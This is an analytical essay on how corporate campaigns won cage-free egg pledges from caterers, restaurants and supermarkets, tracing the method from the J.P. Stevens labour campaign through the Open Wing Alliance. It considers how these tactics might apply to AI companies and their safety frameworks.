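# Cage-free egg campaigns as a model for campaigns aimed at AI companies

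## What a corporate campaign is, and who runs them against food and AI companies

A corporate campaign is an organised effort to make a particular company change a policy, through negotiation backed by the threat of public pressure. American trade unionists developed the method in the 1970s. Animal-welfare groups later adopted it, and since 2015 they have used it to win about 2,600 public promises from food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In 2023 and 2024, people from the animal movement began applying it to AI companies.

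A corporate campaign has several parts, which can succeed or fail separately. A group may be good at extracting promises but poor at getting companies to keep them. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of the egg campaigns work on AI companies than whether the whole model does. Answering that requires knowing what the parts are and who uses them.

### The campaign against J.P. Stevens

J.P. Stevens was the second-largest textile company in the United States, with most of its mills in the South, where unions were weak. Unions began trying to organise its workers in 1963, and the company fired union supporters in response. Minchin (2005), in *Organizing a Labor Law Violator*, counts fifteen cases of labour-law violations between 1965 and 1976. In 1976 the clothing and textile workers' union called a consumer boycott. Ray Rogers, who worked for the union, thought a boycott was too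 weak. According to *The "Corporate Campaign" Strategy*, an account by Corporate Campaign, Inc., the firm Rogers later founded, less than a third of Stevens's output went to consumers, and that third was sold under dozens of brand names. Rogers instead put pressure on the company's bankers, insurers and directors. Supporters flooded the chairman of Avon Products with letters and calls until he left Stevens's board. Stevens's own chairman was a director of a bank and an insurer. The union threatened to withdraw its money from the bank and to run rival candidates for the insurer's board, and he gave up both seats. Stevens signed its first union contract in October 1980.

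Rogers's own firm is hardly a neutral judge of how much he contributed to the settlement, but it cites a Stevens vice-president who told fellow textile managers in 1981 that the corporate campaign had been the most effective of the union's three main tactics. Stevens also insisted on a clause in the settlement forbidding the union to run another corporate campaign. Minchin is less positive about what the union gained. The labour movement spent more than $30 million over twenty years and organised about 7 per cent of the company's workers, and most of the mills stayed as they were after the settlement. The boycott and the corporate campaign even made recruitment harder, since managers could tell employees that the union was out to destroy their jobs.

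Rogers had tried the approach once before, against a trouser manufacturer called Farah. Labour and human-rights groups used it widely after Stevens, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories at Swarthmore College. A pioneer among animal advocates was Henry Spira, a New York activist who campaigned in 1980 against the cosmetics company Revlon over its tests on animals. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Lewis Bollard, February 23, 2017* (2017) reports that Spira turned to farm animals in the early 1990s because there were so many more of them.

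### Cages, and the people who buy the eggs

A battery cage is a small wire cage for egg-laying hens. It is about the size of a microwave oven and usually holds four to eleven hens (Bollard 2016, *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms*). Until 2000 the big American fast-food chains accepted eggs from hens that had 48 square inches of space each, about half a sheet of letter paper. A hen in such a cage cannot perch, flap her wings or lay in a nest.

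Cage-free hens live in barns or aviaries (barns with several levels) and may have no access to the outdoors. "Enriched" cages are roomier than battery cages and have a perch and a nesting box. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012 but still allows enriched ones. A company that promises to go cage-free rules out both kinds of cage. Bollard cites a review in which Dutch researchers scored housing systems for welfare from 0 to 10. Battery cages scored 0, enriched cages 2.3, and every cage-free system at least 5.8.

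Some animal activists dispute that cage-free barns are an improvement. Direct Action Everywhere, a protest group, argued that hens in these barns die more often, breathe worse air and suffer more stress and crowding than caged hens. The group relied mainly on research by a coalition funded by the egg industry and large food companies. Bollard, who ran the farm-animal programme at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, replied that the coalition had found no difference in stress and had not reported on crowding. He thought the comparison of deaths and air quality was unfair because the cage-free hens had grown up partly in cages, belonged to a breed that cage-free farms seldom use, and lived under a manager who had only ever run caged barns. His criticism of that one study is fair, but it leaves open how well an ordinary farmer manages the change. Bollard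 was also defending his own decisions, as he had just recommended $2.5 million for cage-free campaigns.

For years, much advocacy had targeted consumers through leaflets, online adverts and appeals to give up meat and eggs. Bollard had seen no compelling evidence that this changed diets. The best study he knew of, on adverts by the group Mercy For Animals, detected no fall in the amount of animal products people ate, though he acknowledged that it may have been too small to detect one. Shoppers who do care often don't act on it when they shop. In surveys collected in Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* (2026), 78 per cent of Americans say they would prefer to buy cage-free eggs, but when researchers asked what people would pay, 55 per cent would not pay any extra.

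Companies looked like easier targets, partly because a single company can buy so many eggs. Fortune (2015) compared the 258 eggs that an average American would eat that year with the 230 million that Aramark, a catering company, would buy. A handful of Aramark executives could therefore adopt a policy covering as many eggs as about 890,000 people eat. Josh Balk, who negotiated with companies for the Humane Society of the United States, also thought company policies had an advantage over legislation because they apply wherever the company buys eggs, so producers can't avoid them by moving cages across a border. The buyers were also getting bigger. Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) notes that the four largest American food retailers held 13 per cent of the market in 1990 and later held 33 per cent.

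The public still matters, but shoppers no longer have to pay more for eggs. The company only has to fear their bad opinion. In one survey of a grocery chain's customers, 46 per cent said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the store broke a cage-free promise. Most of them probably would not, given how the same public responds to egg prices, but an executive deciding whether to risk a campaign cannot be sure of that.

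### The method, part by part

The groups differ in style, but a campaign usually runs in this order:

1. Campaigners choose a target, typically a company that buys a great deal, values its good name and has rivals likely to follow it.
2. They settle on an ask, the specific change that they demand of the company.
3. They make private contact with executives who have the power to decide.
4. If the company refuses, they begin escalation, a planned move from private contact to progressively stronger public pressure.
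5. The company makes a pledge, a public promise to carry out the stated change, usually by a stated date.
6. Campaigners rank companies on a scorecard, a published grading of several companies against the same criteria.
7. They track each pledge, recording its deadline and checking whether the company has kept it.

The EA Forum's *Corporate animal welfare campaigns*, a reference page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reports that dialogue alone won the vast majority of pledges. It draws on Chicken Watch, the public database in which animal groups record chicken-welfare pledges, deadlines and fulfilment. A count of pledges doesn't show why companies agreed. They may have been persuaded, or, as the page tentatively suggests, executives may have watched a competitor endure months of protest and given way before they were targeted themselves.

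The choice of demand affects the rest of the campaign. "No eggs from caged hens" is a single change that is easy to explain to customers and fairly easy to check. According to Faunalytics, a pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free, and advocates may look for confirmation in company reports, from suppliers or through outside audits. The Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge for chickens raised for meat, has five requirements: more space, better-equipped barns, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside audits. A company can meet three of these and still be breaking the pledge, and the slower-growing breeds cost producers more.

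Pledge deadlines are less reliable than they look. Faunalytics observes that companies often accepted a deadline under pressure, or copied their competitors' deadline, without first working out how long the change would take. The fulfilment rate is the share of pledges past their deadline that companies have kept. Backsliding means postponing, narrowing, silently deleting or openly withdrawing a pledge.

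### The animal groups

The Humane League began as a grassroots group in Philadelphia in 2005 and came to specialise in corporate campaigns. In 2016 it founded the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition that wins and enforces chicken-welfare pledges. *The Humane League Celebrates 20 Years of Progress for Farm Animals* (Wagner, 2025) puts the coalition's size at 84 organisations in 72 countries and is also the source of the figure of 2,600 pledges. Coefficient Giving puts the number of companies at more than 3,400. The lower count is more consistent with Faunalytics' report that just over 1,000 pledges, or 40 per cent of the total, fell due in 2025, which implies a total of a little over 2,500.

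Mercy For Animals, which Nathan Runkle founded in 1999, spent its first decade mainly on undercover investigations of farms. It now negotiates with food companies and publishes rankings of them, such as its *Fifth Edition of the Canada Animal Welfare Scorecard* (2026). Humane World for Animals, founded in 1954, is the oldest and broadest of these organisations. It is not connected to The Humane League, despite their similar names and shared causes. It was called the Humane Society of the United States until February 2025, when it and its international sister organisation took a common new name (Humane World Action Fund, 2025). All three groups contributed to the wave of cage-free pledges in 2015 and 2016. The Washington Post's *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* reported that nearly 200 American companies made such pledges within two years.

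People in the movement divide such groups into "good cops", who cooperate with companies, and "bad cops", who pressure them. Schiønning, a co-founder of the animal group Anima International, described the weaknesses of both in *The good, the bad, and the fair cop* (2026). The cooperative group learns a lot about companies' real difficulties and can deal with many companies at once, but it has little leverage. A company determined to do nothing can meet with it once or twice a year and cite the meetings as proof of effort. The pressuring group has leverage only if the pressure is strong. Schiønning thinks it often is not, because a handful of people with a small budget cannot keep a protest going for years, and companies have learned to wait.

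He recommends doing both from within one organisation, and gives an example. A large retailer, which he does not name, quietly narrowed a cage-free pledge that his group had publicly praised. The campaigners asked six times for a meeting, then compiled all their past praise in a document and pointed out how the breach would look beside it. Meanwhile, a partner group approached the retailer's global headquarters. After nine months and 42 messages, the retailer restored the original pledge. Outsiders cannot check the story, and he tells it to support his own approach. The tactic is still plausible, because a company that has accepted public praise for a promise has more to lose by breaking it.

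The large groups already both help companies and pressure them. Humane World for Animals' *Ending animal cruelty* describes how the group helps companies find cage-free farmers and trains the farmers, and how it filed a complaint with the American securities regulator when McDonald's was slow to keep a promise about pigs. The Humane League and its alliance lean more towards pressure.

### The AI companies and their watchdogs

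The comparison involves only a few AI companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, also build large general-purpose systems. Campaigners' demands on these companies often concern a safety framework, a published policy that says which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such abilities might include breaking into computer networks unaided or giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon. In the Seoul commitments, made at an international AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised among other things to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. This gave watchdogs a public promise with a deadline, which was already familiar to egg campaigners.

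The AI watchdogs are younger and smaller than the animal groups. A former cage-free campaigner founded one of them, The Midas Project. The Future of Life Institute, an older non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. *Corporate campaigns work: a key learning for AI Safety*, an essay Jamie Harris published on the EA Forum in August 2023, explicitly draws on the animal movement.

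A supermarket buys its eggs, so it can go cage-free by changing what it orders while the farmer rebuilds the barn. An AI company makes the product that campaigners are worried about, so it cannot pass their demand to a supplier and has to change its own research and release dates.

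## How American food companies came to promise cage-free eggs

Before 2015, cage-free pledges covered fewer than 5 per cent of American hens. By April 2017 they covered about 70 per cent of the country's non-organic flock, according to Bollard's *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (2017). Most of the pledges came within about eighteen months, after campaign groups had spent ten years on slower work with universities, caterers and state voters.

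### Ten years of small gains

The Humane League started with university dining halls. Its activists got student governments to pass resolutions, collected signatures door to door in dormitories and asked graduates to withhold donations, The Washington Post reported. Catering companies such as Aramark run many of these dining halls, so a campaign at one university also reached a company with many other clients.

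The Humane Society of the United States, meanwhile, wrote to the chief executives of big food companies. *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals* (Shields, Shapiro and Rowan, 2017) is an insider account of this work, as all three authors worked for the Humane Society or its international arm. Most commitments companies made in those years were small. Kraft switched a million eggs to cage-free in 2011, while the merged Kraft Heinz later used about 313 million eggs a year. Costco promised in 2007 to go entirely cage-free but set no date.

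Californian voters gave the groups more leverage in 2008, when 63.5 per cent approved Proposition 2, which required farmers to give hens room to turn around and spread their wings. In 2010 the legislature extended the rule to all shell eggs sold in the state, including some 20 million a day from elsewhere. Both measures took effect on 1 January 2015.

In between, the corporate work on eggs stalled. In 2011 the Humane Society agreed with United Egg Producers, the industry's trade association, to seek a federal law replacing battery cages with enriched ones. The Humane Society then turned its attention to the crates that confine pregnant pigs. Congress never passed the law, the agreement collapsed in 2014, and late that year the groups resumed their work on cages.

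This pause suggests what happens when nobody is campaigning. In April 2012 Burger King promised to use only cage-free eggs within five years. Bollard, writing for Open Philanthropy in March 2016, said no other major food company made such a pledge in the next two years, and took this as evidence that pledges don't spread without advocates. There was at least one exception. Shanker (2015), in *How the Humane Society convinced nearly 100 food companies*, reported for Fortune that the caterer Sodexo promised in August 2012 to make all its shell eggs cage-free by July 2014. One follower is still far fewer than a hundred, but California's sales law was also more than two years away in 2012, so the absence of campaigners was not the only difference between that year and 2015.

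### The caterers and McDonald's

In February 2015 Sodexo extended its cage-free policy to liquid eggs, which are sold out of the shell, with a deadline of 2020. This brought its total to the equivalent of 239 million eggs a year. Aramark promised to use only cage-free eggs by 2020, after what The Humane League (2016) describes as a brief grassroots campaign. Compass Group, the largest of the three caterers, made a similar promise. Sources disagree on whether Aramark and Compass made their announcements before Sodexo (Shields and colleagues) or after it (The Humane League), but all three companies had committed by early April. Together they bought roughly a billion eggs a year.

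McDonald's followed on 9 September 2015, announcing that its nearly 16,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada would use only cage-free eggs within ten years. It reported in *McDonald's to Fully Transition to Cage-Free Eggs For all Restaurants* (2015) that it was buying about two billion eggs a year in the United States, of which a little over 13 million, or less than 1 per cent, were cage-free.

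Campaigners had been pressing McDonald's for a long time. Henry Spira met the company in 1989, and the Humane Society met it in 2005. Whenever Paul Shapiro, who led the Humane Society's farm-animal work, raised the issue of cages, the company answered that the market could not supply enough cage-free eggs. The company changed in 2015. Sales were falling, and Steve Easterbrook became chief executive in March. He had run the British business, which already used free-range eggs, and British campaigners approached him about doing the same in America. Kowitt (2016), in *Inside McDonald's Bold Decision to Go Cage-Free*, also reports that the head of the American business had been pressing for the change before Easterbrook took over.

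McDonald's had helped to set up the industry coalition whose study found more deaths among cage-free hens, and an executive at Cargill, which manages the company's egg supply, told Kowitt that the science favoured enriched cages. But customers had no idea what an enriched cage was, so McDonald's would have got no credit for spending money on these roomier cages.

McDonald's bought only a small share of American eggs. Strom (2015), in *McDonald’s Plans a Shift to Eggs From Only Cage-Free Hens*, put the share at a little over 4 per cent, but also gave national output for a single month as 7.41 billion eggs, which suggests a share nearer 2 per cent. Other companies probably paid attention more because McDonald's was famous and careful about costs than because of how many eggs it bought. By Shields and colleagues' count, nearly a hundred major companies, including Taco Bell and Wendy's, made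 similar promises in the following months.

### The supermarkets

Supermarkets held out longer (WGBH, 2016). Unlike caterers, who choose which eggs to serve, supermarkets sell caged and cage-free eggs side by side, and the chains argued that customers should be free to choose.

The Humane Society had spent much of 2015 campaigning against Costco, which sold 2.9 billion eggs a year. It released undercover footage from a supplier that packed eggs from caged hens in cartons showing hens in a pasture. It also filed a shareholder proposal and enlisted Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling. Costco's chief executive refused at first, but in December the company recommitted to going cage-free.

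Fortune (2016) reported that Target promised in January 2016 to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025. That same month, Mercy For Animals, with support from Open Philanthropy, began a campaign against Safeway, which gave in at the start of March. Kroger followed by the end of March. On 5 April, after about ten years of meetings with the Humane Society, Walmart, which sold a quarter of all American groceries, set the same 2025 deadline. By 25 April, 14 of the 15 largest grocers had announced deadlines. Publix, the last, announced one in July, after the Humane Society had made a television commercial about twenty people stuck in a lift.

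The following counts show how fast the promises accumulated. They come from different people, who did not all start counting from the same date or include the same companies. They exclude Fortune's April 2015 figure of "nearly 100 food companies" because it also covers promises about pigs and calves.

| Date | Cage-free pledges | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | The three largest caterers, buying about a billion eggs a year | Shanker |
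| December 2015 | More than 100 companies | The Humane Society, in Common Dreams (2015) |
| March 2016 | More than 100 major companies since 2014, including eight of the top ten restaurant chains | Bollard, for Open Philanthropy |
| August 2016 | Nearly 200 companies in two years, buying about half of American eggs | The Washington Post |
| April 2017 | More than 200 companies, including all of the top 25 grocers | Bollard |
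| End of 2017 | More than 300 companies, with more than 240 million hens in their supply chains | Bollard, writing in 2019 |

### One ingredient, one answer, one date

Campaigners asked each company to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a named year. The request concerned one ingredient, and a company could answer yes or no. A full pledge covered all the company's eggs, liquid as well as shell, within a stated territory. The caterers generally accepted a 2020 deadline, and most of the restaurants and supermarkets gave themselves about ten years.

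Each part of this corrected a flaw in earlier promises. Costco's 2007 pledge had no deadline, and Sodexo's 2012 pledge left out liquid eggs. Several fast-food chains had promised that only 2 to 5 per cent of their eggs would be cage-free, which let them advertise the change while still buying nearly all their eggs from caged hens. The groups had also been competing for executives' attention with different demands, and according to Bollard, this was the first time most of them agreed to concentrate on one issue.

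The campaigns' demand also relied on views the public already held. Animal Charity Evaluators (2014) observed that campaigns against confinement succeeded much faster than campaigns for vegan food. The Humane League's campaigns over cages took a few months at most. Compassion Over Killing had publicly urged Dunkin' Donuts to offer a dairy-free milk at all its shops since at least 2010, and the chain agreed only in 2014. Few people object to eating animals, but many dislike cages once they see them, so a company that defended cages had few customers on its side.

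Shanker's Fortune article describes how Josh Balk of the Humane Society asked companies to switch to cage-free eggs. He often began with a polite email to the chief executive. In meetings he showed figures, photographs and film, made no accusations, and acknowledged that a company could not do anything that would harm its business. Tod MacKenzie, Aramark's head of public affairs, said the two sides had the consumer in common. They disagreed about cost. The Humane Society cited a 2005 study that put the difference at about a penny an egg, or about $2.3 million a year for Aramark's 230 million eggs. MacKenzie would not disclose a figure but called the premium "hefty". Balk argued that cages had hidden costs too, such as angry customers and food-safety problems. Aramark explained why its suppliers could not switch at once. Because the deadline was five years away, the two sides could agree without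 settling their dispute over cost.

The article makes the process sound friendly and does not mention the grassroots campaign that The Humane League says came before Aramark's pledge. Both men had reasons to tell it that way. Companies don't like to appear to have given in to pressure, and Balk needed the next chief executive he emailed to reply. Courtesy and pressure probably both mattered, since an executive who knows that protesters are ready to act has more reason to accept a polite meeting.

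### Bollard's explanation

Bollard begins with what the movement had done before 2015. Its investigators had filmed inside egg farms for fifteen years. The campus campaigns had made the issue respectable and trained people who later ran the corporate campaigns. Even the 5 per cent pledges had helped by leading egg producers to build some cage-free barns. California and Michigan had passed laws against battery cages, more than 60 food companies had promised to give up pig crates, and Europe had banned the battery cage.

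Much of this depends on features of the egg trade. A cage is easy to film, and viewers can see what is wrong with it without any training. Companies knew that what they were promising was possible, because European farmers had used cage-free barns for decades and several multinationals were already buying cage-free eggs in Britain. Egg producers who sold to California also had to change their hens' housing regardless of what restaurants decided.

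His next group of factors concerns cooperation. Over ten years, advocates got to know decision-makers at large food companies and found allies among them. They held annual multi-day sessions to help food buyers write workable policies. They filed shareholder proposals that thanked companies for earlier reforms, and bought trade-press advertisements congratulating companies that had pledged, which also showed competitors where the industry was going. A group in another field could do all of this. Advocates also took one sector at a time, from caterers to fast food to manufacturers to grocers. This depended on each sector having several similar companies that watched each other closely.

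When a company refused, the groups planned a campaign against it. They usually tried to meet the company first to describe the plan, and many companies committed after seeing it. If a company still refused, the groups used petitions, street protests, advertisements near its headquarters, celebrities and shareholder resolutions. These tactics aren't specific to eggs either, though Bollard thinks online video worked especially well because companies had used pictures of contented hens and their customers felt deceived. Video would have been less of a threat to a company that had never advertised good treatment of animals.

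Bollard's list leaves out the fact that farmers bore most of the cost. An official at the US Department of Agriculture told Kowitt that the change could cost about $7 billion, roughly what the egg industry earned in a year of retail sales. A cage-free henhouse cost farmers two to three times as much as a caged one. McDonald's said it would absorb some of the cost, but other buyers gave no sign of doing so. A restaurant chain could therefore announce a reform and leave others to find the capital. Companies would probably have been slower to make these promises if they had owned the henhouses.

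Bollard cautions that much or all of the success may have been inevitable once companies had made the early pledges, and in 2016 he worried that Open Philanthropy's grants might have been superfluous. He is confident, though, that the pledges would not have happened without the campaigners. Before the grants, the groups together spent less than $1 million a year campaigning against battery cages and had fewer than seven people working on the issue full time, but they had already won over the caterers and McDonald's.

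He bases his claim that campaigners were necessary on conversations with negotiators, which he checked with senior executives at two companies; on press releases that companies and advocates issued jointly; and on timing, such as Costco's reversal during a campaign. This is reasonable evidence for particular companies, but most of it comes from people who took part, and it is weaker than a statistical test. He adds that without the campaigns the industry might have settled on something other than cage-free eggs. In March 2015 the coalition that McDonald's and General Mills supported was still largely endorsing enriched cages.

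### Why one pledge led to another

Balk told Animal Charity Evaluators in 2014 that the first victory in an area is the hardest. He had seen this with pig crates. After McDonald's promised in 2012 to give them up, the Humane Society went back to its other contacts and asked why they could not do what a price-sensitive hamburger chain had done. Nearly 60 companies followed within three years.

Each egg pledge similarly made the next one easier. It showed that a competitor's accountants had reviewed the change and accepted it, reduced the risk of being the only company paying more for eggs, and gave farmers a reason to build cage-free houses. For years McDonald's had said that it could not make a pledge because there were too few cage-free eggs, but more became available after it did. In October 2015 two of the largest producers, Cal-Maine and Rose Acre, announced a joint cage-free operation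 in Texas for 2.9 million hens. The president of Big Dutchman USA, which sells henhouse equipment, said in January 2016 that most American producers ordering new houses were choosing cage-free systems, according to WGBH (2016).

The position of companies that had not pledged got worse as others did. When a hundred supermarkets and restaurants sold eggs from caged hens, a campaign against any one of them could look arbitrary. By the summer of 2016, Publix was the only one of the 15 largest grocers without a deadline, and campaigners could concentrate on it. By then, the Open Philanthropy grants also allowed them to run larger campaigns and more of them at once.

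Competitors learned to move quickly. When The Humane League and its allies turned to chickens raised for meat, Aramark resisted for five weeks before it accepted their demands. Compass accepted them within 30 minutes of Aramark, David Coman-Hidy, The Humane League's president, said in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with David Coman-Hidy of The Humane League* (2017). Half an hour is too short to redesign a supply chain. Compass may have prepared its answer while it watched Aramark, but the speed suggests that companies were responding to each other at least as much as to concern for the chickens' welfare.

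### What the distant deadlines bought

Companies had practical reasons for waiting ten years. Fewer than one hen in ten was cage-free in 2015. Farmers needed building permits, and only a few companies made the specialised equipment they needed. A henhouse lasts about 30 years, so perhaps a third of existing henhouses would have worn out by 2025 anyway. Greg Herbruck, a Michigan farmer who supplied McDonald's, expected to remodel 26 of his henhouses and rebuild another five for that customer alone.

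The distant deadline also made it easier for companies to agree. An executive could take credit for the announcement immediately, while most of the expense would come years later and might fall to a successor. This suited campaigners as long as they needed pledges to persuade other companies, because a pledge for 2025 was as useful for persuading a competitor as one for 2018.

It was less effective at getting barns built. Most pledges set no intermediate targets, and many companies did not report their progress. Buyers had little reason to pay more for cage-free eggs before the deadline, and farmers had little reason to build barns until buyers placed orders. Bollard warned in 2019 that there would not be enough cage-free eggs if every buyer waited until 2025. The head of United Egg Producers had already said in 2016 that the industry would not be ready by 2025.

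Some pledges also had conditions that could excuse a company from meeting them. Supermarket News' *Walmart makes cage-free egg pledge* (2016) reports that Walmart's pledge was subject to available supply, affordability and customer demand. A retailer can influence all three because it sets the prices of both caged and cage-free eggs. This mattered because retailers accounted for 81 per cent of the eggs that pledges covered.

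The groups knew that companies might not keep their promises. Animal Charity Evaluators had noted in 2014 that companies did not always report on promises with distant deadlines, and that advocates could not easily check them. Burger King later postponed the 2017 deadline it had set in 2012. In July 2017 Coman-Hidy called enforcement "a looming project" and said that The Humane League intended to make an example of companies that missed the early deadlines, before the much larger group of promises fell due in 2025.

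## How the Open Wing Alliance raises pressure on a company

The American pledges of 2015 and 2016 did little for hens in other countries. Asia alone produces roughly 60 per cent of the world's eggs, and a company that had promised to change its American supply could go on buying eggs from caged hens elsewhere. The Humane League set up the Open Wing Alliance to campaign across borders. One of the alliance's first big targets was Carrefour, the largest or second-largest retailer in France, depending on the measure. Carrefour appears to have settled without a public campaign. Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, Pizza Hut and Taco Bell, held out through three months of public campaigning in 2021, so its case shows the later stages of the alliance's pressure.

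### The approach to Carrefour

Open Philanthropy, which funds the alliance, has published an account of the negotiation based on interviews with two of the alliance's leaders. In 2016, few French companies had a cage-free policy. Aaron Ross, who led the alliance's corporate strategy, hoped that if one of the largest retailers promised to go cage-free, the others would follow. This kind of research places no burden on the company, and a company that already has a sound policy drops off the list.

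Private contact comes next and can last a long time if the company stalls. Tyler Johnston, who worked on corporate outreach at The Humane League, described it in an interview with the writer Amber. Campaigners look for someone with the power to decide, who may be a regional supply manager rather than the chief executive. They explain that customers dislike cages, and they answer technical questions, such as how to move from one housing system to another. Some executives need little persuading. Johnston had heard of one, at a major fast-food chain, who cried on a call about how the company's birds lived. This stage takes a few hours of the company's staff time. It ends when the company agrees, and the two sides then draft a plan together.

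A warning gives the company a reason to decide. In September 2016 Ross met Carrefour's executives at their offices in Massy, outside Paris. He told them that if they refused, the alliance and L214, a French member group, would send protesters in chicken costumes to the head office and the shops, buy advertisements and shame the company on social media, until people associated Carrefour's name with cruelty to animals. The warning itself did Carrefour no harm, but its executives now had to weigh the threatened campaign against the price of cage-free eggs. A warning is stronger with a launch date, because executives can put off discussing an undated one until the next meeting. Open Philanthropy's account mentions no launch date. The two sides argued instead about the deadline for the pledge, and the meeting ended without agreement.

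They kept negotiating, and Carrefour agreed within a few months. Chicken Watch dates the pledge to 15 December 2016 and lists deadlines of 2020 for eggs sold under Carrefour's own brand and 2025 for all shell eggs in its French shops. Setting separate deadlines may have resolved the dispute, since a retailer can change its own-brand eggs sooner than it can drop other companies' brands.

Ross was threatening something the alliance had not yet done. Berlin (2026), in *10 Years of Change for Chickens*, a history published by The Humane League, reports that the alliance began with six groups and did not launch its first coordinated global campaign, against General Mills, until February 2017. Carrefour's executives could find out what The Humane League had done to American companies. L214, a respected group that had already built a relationship with Carrefour, took part in the negotiations, which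 showed the executives that the alliance could also mount a large campaign in France.

According to Open Philanthropy's account, each of the top five French retailers followed Carrefour in the next few months. The dates in the Chicken Watch database only partly support this. The French arm of Lidl, a German discount chain, had pledged in October 2016, two months before Carrefour. Intermarché followed in January 2017, E.Leclerc in February and Auchan in April, but the database lists Casino's pledge in May 2018 and Système U's in October 2019. Three large competitors pledging within about four months is still a fast response, but it was less complete than the alliance remembers, and Carrefour did not clearly start it.

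### Going public against Yum! Brands

For some companies, the public launch is enough. Hilton had promised to go cage-free in 19 countries but met its deadline in only some of them. According to a commenter on Saulius's *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments*, an essay on the EA Forum, Hilton would not say where it had fallen behind or why, so The Humane League launched a global campaign on 8 May 2019. Hilton released a global cage-free policy 24 hours later. General Mills took two weeks. Few customers can have heard of the campaign against Hilton within a day, let alone changed hotels, so Hilton had probably decided on its response beforehand and waited to see whether the campaigners would follow through.

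Yum! Brands had almost 50,000 restaurants and did not agree to the alliance's demand when the campaign launched. The alliance gathered signatures on a petition and then asked the signers to take further action. On 2 June 2021, when the petition had passed 100,000 signatures, The Humane League (2021) asked supporters to call a number that connected them to a Yum! executive at random, to post the address of a hostile website under Pizza Hut's latest Facebook post, and to email KFC's customer-care staff. A signature places little burden on a company, but hundreds of calls and emails take up employees' time, and comments under an advertisement reach the customers the company paid to reach. A company can still wait for supporters to lose interest, so campaigns add other kinds of pressure.

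Protesters gathered in 11 countries, including Nigeria, where nobody had protested for chicken welfare before. Protests bring the dispute to the managers of particular restaurants and give newspapers something to photograph. Schiønning admits that animal groups can rarely get hundreds of people to turn up, even in countries where surveys show that most of the public supports them. The threat to Yum! therefore came more from the number of countries where its brands faced the same complaint than from the size of any one protest.

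In late June the alliance drove a billboard around Plano, Texas, where Yum! has its global headquarters, and parked it outside the building. The billboard could reach few of KFC's customers, but the company's staff would have had trouble missing it. The Humane League (2021) also published the email address of the vice-president responsible for government affairs and sustainability, and asked supporters to write to him by name. Pressure on an individual is unpleasant in a way that a fall in sales is not, and it ends only when the company settles or the campaigners give up. Johnston says that chief sustainability officers are often allies of the campaigners, because many of them want to push their company to do better. The emails might help such an officer persuade colleagues, but there is a risk that they might turn the officer against the campaigners.

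Ray Rogers had gone further against J.P. Stevens by pressuring its bankers and insurers. The alliance describes nothing similar in its accounts of the Yum! campaign. Its members do try to reach a company's local businesses through the head office, which may help them if it has already settled. For example, Carrefour's French staff worked with a Turkish member group to win a pledge from CarrefourSA, Turkey's fifth-largest retailer.

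Yum! settled in two steps. On 26 August it released a policy for the United States, Western Europe and other leading markets. A week later, according to Animal Equality's *Yum! Goes Cage-Free* (2021), it extended the promise to more than 150 countries and regions. Most restaurants were to switch to cage-free eggs by 2026 and the rest by 2030, with a progress report every year. The first policy probably covered the markets where cage-free eggs were easiest to buy, and Yum! may have hoped it would be enough to end the campaign. Or the two sides may already have been negotiating the wider policy, since a week is very little time to research egg supplies in another hundred countries.

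Once a company makes a pledge, campaigners stop and praise it in public. Johnston, in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, gives the example of Mercy For Animals, which commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a promise about meat chickens. He doubts that whoever wrote the statement thought Popeyes had stopped mistreating animals. The praise showed Popeyes and its competitors that the pressure would stop for a company that moved first. If the group had immediately demanded more, they would have learned that giving in brings no relief. Schiønning thinks the prospect of praise can itself persuade a company to sign. Campaigners may also praise a company for keeping its promise, as The Humane League did in 2026 when Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and restaurants for travellers, fulfilled its global pledge.

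### What the members share

David Coman-Hidy, The Humane League's president in 2016, recalls that the egg industry was one of two obstacles to campaigning abroad. The other was that animal groups in many regions were competing with one another, duplicating work or openly fighting.

The Open Wing Alliance coordinates local groups without merging them. Alexandria Beck, speaking as its director, said The Humane League chose to recruit existing groups instead of opening branches around the world. These groups already had an organisation, volunteers and knowledge of their own country. Members commit to the shared goal of ending battery cages and accept some basic rules and responsibilities, but they choose their own tactics and may run other campaigns in their own names. A group that has won pledges from nearly every company in its country can start campaigning for chickens raised for meat, or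 help put pressure on a company abroad.

The Open Wing Alliance offers its members training, a library of campaign materials, yearly meetings and, in some cases, grants. It has given out more than $14 million over ten years. A small amount of support can achieve a lot where nobody has asked companies for pledges before. A Peruvian group with two employees used part of its grant to publish videos of caged and cage-free farms, and won more than 22 pledges.

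When the target is a multinational, regional leaders coordinate the members, as they did from Thailand, Brazil, Romania, Spain and other countries during the Yum! campaign. Each group can adapt the common demand to its own public. In New Zealand, Animals Aotearoa pointed out in its petition *KFC, Taco Bell, Pizza Hut stop supporting animal abuse* that almost all the country's food companies had already promised to give up eggs from caged hens. Groups can also divide the work. When members wanted Subway to extend its cage-free policy to Asia, some negotiated with its local managers while others campaigned against the company. Subway extended the policy to seven Asian countries.

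This arrangement lets a small group make a threat that it could not carry out alone. A company that may ignore two people in Lima or Istanbul has more reason to respond if they can call on groups in dozens of other countries where it does business. The alliance also gives local groups some protection. When groups in the Baltic states faced legal threats during a campaign, they had support from abroad, and they later won pledges from retailers with more than 70 per cent of the Baltic market.

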